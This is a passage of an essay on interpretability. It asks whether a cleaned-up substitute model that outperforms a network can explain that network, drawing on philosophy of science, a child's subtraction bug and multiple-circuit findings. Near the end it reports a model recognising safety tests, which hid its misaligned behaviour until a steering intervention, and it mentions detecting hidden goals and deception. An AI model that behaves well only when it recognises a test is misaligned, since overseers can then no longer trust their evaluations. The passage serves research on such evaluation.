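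Neurons have a clear advantage over transcoder features because the original network certainly contains them. But researchers still have to describe what neurons do, and a description used to predict a neuron's activity is itself a substitute model. Tigges and colleagues tested such descriptions by deleting neurons and putting back the activity simulated from the descriptions. For strong activations, this repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. As with any residual, the other 27 percent could contain errors, useful computation or both.

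## Whether a cleaned-up model can explain the thing it improves on

Suppose researchers knew that everything a substitute leaves out of a network only does harm. The denoising interpretation would then be true, but the substitute would still give right answers where the network gives wrong ones. This knowledge wouldn't settle whether the substitute explains the network, because people disagree about what an explanation may leave out.

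### The argument that it can

The case for yes has three premises:

1. What needs explaining is the original's success, such as a network's ability to add.
2. The residual contributes nothing to that success.
3. An explanation may omit anything that makes no difference to what it explains.

The cleaned-up model explains the original's success because it omits only the residual, the parts that had no role in that success. On this argument, its higher score doesn't count against the explanation, because the gain comes from dropping those parts.

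The case for omitting things from an explanation comes from work on idealisation, which Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, describes as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. The philosopher Michael Strevens gives a procedure for deciding what to omit. It begins with a full account of the causes of an event and removes as much as possible while the account still guarantees that the event happens. The causes that remain are the ones that made a difference to the event. Rice, in *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, quotes Strevens as calling the factors that idealised models distort "explanatory irrelevancies".

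Under Boyle's law, one of Strevens's examples, a gas at constant temperature halves in volume when the pressure doubles. The textbook explanation treats the molecules as points that never collide with each other. Real molecules collide all the time, but the collisions make no difference to the law.

Whether a detail is irrelevant depends on what someone wants to explain. For one mole of carbon dioxide in 25 litres at 300 kelvin, the ideal-gas formula gives a pressure of 0.985 atmospheres. A standard correction for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them gives 0.981. In half a litre, the ideal formula gives 49 atmospheres and the corrected one gives 39. Size and attraction hardly affect the pressure of the thin gas, but they explain why the compressed gas's pressure is a fifth lower than the ideal formula predicts.

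A network also differs from a gas in that it models something else, such as house prices or English text, so a substitute can differ from the network by modeling the prices or text more accurately. The ideal gas model can describe a real gas well or badly, but it cannot outperform the gas, because a gas's departures from Boyle's law are not errors.

Weisberg distinguishes three kinds of idealisation, two of which are relevant to the denoising interpretation. In Galilean idealisation, scientists simplify because they can't yet handle the details, and they put the details back as their methods improve. In minimalist idealisation, which is where Weisberg places Strevens, they include only the causes that matter and have no reason to add the rest. The denoising interpretation needs the minimalist kind, but many circuits in language models look more like the Galilean kind, since researchers leave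 parts out mainly because the full model is too big to follow. For those circuits, a better score than the full model's is not a reason to stop putting parts back.

### Competence and performance

Linguists have long accepted theories that do better than the people they describe. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from *performance*, what the speaker actually says and understands. Limited memory, distraction and errors affect performance, and Chomsky held that a grammar should describe competence alone.

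English grammar allows the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which means that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat, and the rat died. Most English speakers can't follow it. A grammar that accepts the sentence therefore outperforms the speakers, but Chomsky would still count it as a correct account of what they know. A defender of cleaned-up networks can similarly argue that a cleaned-up model correctly describes the original network's algorithm, even though it performs better because it leaves out the network's noise.

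The distinction between competence and performance depends on evidence that speakers have the knowledge in question. English speakers can work out the sentence with a pencil and enough time, so their initial failure was due to memory. Without some test like that, anyone can save a failed theory by attributing its failures to performance. Chomsky makes this easier by setting aside characteristic errors as well as random ones.

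A similar test is sometimes possible for a network. The full Pythia-1B also named Spain as Madrid's location when it was allowed a few more words, so in this case the knowledge was already in the model before any matrix was truncated.

### The requirement that parts correspond to parts

The strict view starts from a different idea of explanation. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, argue that a model in neuroscience explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribes it, only if its elements plausibly map onto elements of the mechanism. The model's variables should correspond to the mechanism's components or activities, and dependencies between variables should correspond to causal relations.

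One of the models they examine concerns finger movements. People who wag both index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up will suddenly switch to mirror-image movement. The Haken-Kelso-Bunz model describes this with

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ,

where φ is the lag between the two fingers' cycles, 0 for mirror-image movement and π for parallel movement. Parallel movement is stable only while b/a is above ¼. If the ratio falls as the fingers speed up, the equation predicts the switch. But a and b don't stand for anything in the nervous system, so under the mapping requirement the equation is an accurate description of the switch and not an explanation of it.

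The requirement excludes some substitutes already described. Nobody knows of anything inside a clinician that corresponds to the weights in a paramorphic formula. The lookup features of the cross-layer transcoder had no counterparts in the hand-built network.

The requirement is much easier to meet for substitutes that researchers make by deletion. A circuit without the heads that lower the right answer's score contains only heads that the model also contains. It can still fail the requirement, because a head may do a different job once its neighbours are removed, as Drori found in pruned models. But if the remaining heads work as before, the circuit meets the requirement however much it leaves out, because the requirement covers what each part of an explanation must correspond to, not how many parts of the mechanism the explanation must include.

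According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Craver denies that more detail always makes a better explanation and accepts that scientists often omit details for legitimate practical reasons. Some critics have read him and Kaplan as saying that more detail is always better. The two have since specified that a mechanism explains a contrast, meaning why one thing happened rather than another. A circuit without the opposing heads may explain why a model prefers "Mary" to "John", but it can't explain why the model gives "Mary" a probability of 97 percent rather than 99.

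Other philosophers reject the requirement as too narrow. Neurons in several parts of the brain divide their own response by the activity of their neighbours, and different biological mechanisms can carry out that division. The division is so common partly because it makes the brain's signals less redundant, which is a fact about the computation and not about any one mechanism. A cleaned-up network could explain something in the same way. Waves on a circle are an efficient way to add, which helps explain why training with weight decay so often produces them. This would explain why the network came to work as it does, but not what a particular network does with a particular sum.

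### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong." If an explanation were completely faithful to a black box, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. Any separate explanation must therefore be wrong about the original somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90 percent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

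This argument applies equally to a substitute that outperforms the original, because its improvements are still disagreements with the original.

But the conclusion that a completely faithful explanation equals the original follows only if faithfulness covers the model's steps as well as its outputs, because different steps can produce the same outputs. Rudin relies on this distinction elsewhere in the paper. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again typically use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data Rudin has seen. A substitute that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well and still give a false reason for them.

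The conclusion about trust also has a weak point. An explanation that is wrong on a tenth of cases is hard to use if nobody knows which tenth, but users who can identify those cases in advance can rely on it for the rest.

Some philosophers also reply that falsehood is normal in good science. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that science has not historically required strict fidelity to the truth, and tries to separate legitimate idealisation from deceptive explanation. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, treats explanations of black boxes as idealised models of them, which can give understanding without perfect fidelity. I think this refutes the claim that every simplified explanation fails. But it doesn't show that any particular omission is harmless, and the omission that lets a substitute outperform its original is never harmless to someone asking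 about the mistakes the substitute corrects.

Rudin advises using a readable model from the start. A list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that requires more than 130 pieces of information. That is a good reason to replace COMPAS, but the three rules don't explain why COMPAS gave a high score to someone who was refused parole last year.

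### How much of the noise to explain

An explanation of a network has to leave something out, so complete fidelity is the wrong standard for it. A copy of the network's weights on another computer gives the same outputs by the same steps on every input, but it doesn't help anyone understand the network better.

A good interpretation falls somewhere between an exact copy of the model and a crude substitute, but Dmitry Vaintrob, a researcher who brings ideas from physics to interpretability, complains that researchers rarely say where. One crude substitute is a table of which words tend to follow which short phrases. Such a table achieves most of the reduction in loss that a language model does, but it explains almost nothing about the model.

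An explanation of a model shouldn't have to include every behaviour that lowers the loss. A network with spare capacity can memorise individual training examples, each of which lowers the training loss slightly, and an explanation shouldn't have to list them all. Counting only behaviours that help on new text would still include some memorisation. Vaintrob imagines a line of obscure fan fiction that a few dozen enthusiasts have posted online. The line appears in both the training text and the test text, so memorising it helps on both, though it hardly belongs in an explanation of the model.

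Vaintrob proposes adding noise to the network's weights in a way that tends to destroy behaviours that reduce the loss only slightly relative to their complexity. Researchers would then test their interpretation against this degraded network and report how far they had degraded it. For example, they might one day report that an interpretation of a strong model performs as well as that model does when degraded to the loss of a much older one.

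"Noise" in this proposal includes things that help the network, so removing them lowers its score, whereas a cleaned-up model scores higher because it drops things that hurt. The proposal compares an interpretation with this worse version of the network, so an interpretation that scored above the intact network would fail to match that standard, as would one that scored far below it.

### A child who takes the smaller digit from the larger

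Both views are easier to judge in a case with a simple mechanism. Brown and Burton (1978) showed that many of children's arithmetic mistakes come from correctly following a faulty procedure. In one such procedure, the child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top.

| Problem | Child's answer | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 52 − 37 | 25 | 15 |
| 58 − 37 | 21 | 21 |
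| 58 − 39 | 21 | 19 |

Suppose someone offers correct subtraction as a substitute model of this child. There are 4,095 ways to subtract one two-digit number from another that is no smaller. Correct subtraction gets them all right and the child gets 2,475 right, so the two agree on 60 percent of the problems. If we measure fidelity as a share of variance, as Eshbaugh did for house prices, it is 94 percent, because the child's answers are never off by more than 18. If a substitute for a neural network had a perfect score and 94 percent fidelity, it would look excellent, but correct subtraction explains none of the child's 1,620 errors.

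The strict view is right here. Correct subtraction includes borrowing, a step that corresponds to nothing the child does. The rule "take the smaller from the larger" leaves out borrowing and predicts all 1,620 errors exactly, and a teacher needs to know that rule to help the child.

The argument for yes looks stronger if the question is only why the child gets 58 − 37 right. The child takes seven from eight to get one, then three from five to get two, and correct subtraction describes both steps accurately. It doesn't describe what the child does when the lower digit is larger, but that never happens in this problem.

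If the 37 is changed to 39, someone who thought that correct subtraction explained the 21 would expect the answer to fall to 19, but the child writes 21 again. The same rule produced both the right answer and the wrong one, and the child's procedure doesn't divide into correct subtraction and a part that adds mistakes. So the premise that the residual contributes nothing to the success is false here, because correct subtraction leaves out the rule that produced the success. In *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, Rice makes a general objection of this kind to the standard account of idealisation, arguing that idealised models typically distort most features of their targets at once and so don't divide neatly into an accurate part and a harmlessly inaccurate one.

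Another child knows how to borrow but sometimes forgets when tired, and so writes 25 for 52 − 37 today and 15 tomorrow. Correct subtraction explains this child's successes well, because the child really does borrow, and forgetting is separate and only causes errors. The two children might get the same marks on a long enough test, but asking them the same questions on another day would tell them apart.

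Even for the tired child, correct subtraction explains only the right answers. To explain the wrong answer, 25, we also have to say that the child forgot to borrow and what the child does then. The cleaned-up account is part of the full explanation, roughly as Nanda and colleagues' five waves are part of the explanation of their modular addition network.

On problems the child gets right, any method that is always right will agree with the child perfectly, including a calculator or a printed table of answers. That agreement is therefore no evidence of how the child solves the problems. To find out, a teacher has to vary the problems until the child fails, or watch the steps.

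### Several explanations that fit perfectly

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a formal version of the same point. Méloux and colleagues define an interpretability task by the questions an explanation must answer, the explanations that count as candidates, and the way of measuring error. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions,

L(e) = E[D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)],

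where q is a question about the system and D measures how far apart the answers are. Take the questions to be all 4,095 subtraction problems, and let D be 1 for a mismatch and 0 for a match. Correct subtraction scores about 0.40 and the smaller-from-larger rule scores 0. Keep only the problems the child gets right, and both score 0. When some candidate answers every question perfectly, dropping questions can only add to the number of perfect candidates. It can never reduce it.

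Even when a model reproduces the child's errors, more than one explanation may fit. The child may look for the smaller digit and take it from the larger. Or the child may take the lower digit from the upper, get −5 for 2 − 7, and drop the minus sign. These procedures give the same answer to every problem, but a child who follows the second already knows something about negative numbers.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in this network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each of those circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. They found an average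 of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", for example, or as "A without B, or B without A". They tried two algorithms and found both, in 159 places altogether. Each passed a strict causal test, which requires that changing a step in the network changes the output exactly as the algorithm implies.

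As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network in this series had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. These are toy networks with two inputs, and an explanation of a language model would have to match far more varied behaviour. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, so size alone does not remove the problem. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either.

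Redundancy of this kind weakens the premise that the residual contributes nothing. Suppose two neurons each detect the right answer, and the output is correct if either is active. Deleting one changes nothing, so a circuit with only the other perfectly accounts for the network's success, and the deleted neuron looks irrelevant. By the same reasoning, the other neuron looks irrelevant too, yet the network fails if both are deleted. Showing that removing a part makes no difference is therefore not enough to show that the part does nothing, and researchers need to try removals in combination, as Braun and colleagues did with their adversary.

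When several explanations fit perfectly, *The Dead Salmons* recommends that researchers report the whole set rather than one chosen arbitrarily. Some researchers would instead accept any of them, much as physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But someone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm needs evidence that singles it out.

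A method can also find an explanation where there is nothing to explain. Méloux and colleagues gave the language model BERT random weights and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. A simple classifier trained on the network's activity could still tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones better than chance, although the network had learned nothing about either. Random processing preserves some information about the words, and the classifier learned to use it. Méloux and colleagues recommend also running every method on a randomised version of the network. An optimised circuit mask needs the same control. Twenty randomised versions are enough to reach the usual 5 percent significance level.

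### Judging explanations by their usefulness

One response is to stop asking which explanation is true. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead judge methods by *proxy tasks*, measurable tasks chosen because progress on them should mean progress on a real safety problem. Neel Nanda, who led the modular addition study, made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

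Their main example comes from Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0 percent, partly because the model had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations linked to that recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They got this useful result without a complete account of the model.

The team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders is directly relevant to substitute models. Much of the field's work in 2024 went into making autoencoders reconstruct a model's activations with less error. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks what a lower but non-zero error means, and how anyone could use it to learn what the autoencoder is good for. The team learned more by trying autoencoders on tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to generalize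 better to unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

I find the pragmatic position persuasive as advice about research, but it doesn't settle whether a cleaned-up model explains its original. The advice is to choose a task and measure how useful the model is for it. A cleaned-up model is more useful than the original for answering questions correctly, but it may be useless for predicting when the original will fail. The disagreement between the two views therefore becomes a disagreement about which task to choose.

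The team does allow for tasks that test understanding, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers gave a model. More generally, they accept any prediction that follows from an interpretation and could turn out false. A prediction about the original's mistakes would qualify, and a substitute that subtracts correctly would fail that test on the first problem that needs borrowing. But a researcher who chooses that task has already decided that the explanation must be true of the original, including its errors.

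Tests of usefulness can also mislead. The team warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and miss real deception. Méloux and colleagues add that a usefulness test without a randomised control can still give a good score to an explanation of nothing. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, the blogger Yogesh tells researchers, "Either commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric." That is too stark, since the Sonnet result did both to some extent, but researchers do face that choice wherever a better-performing substitute corrects a mistake in the original.
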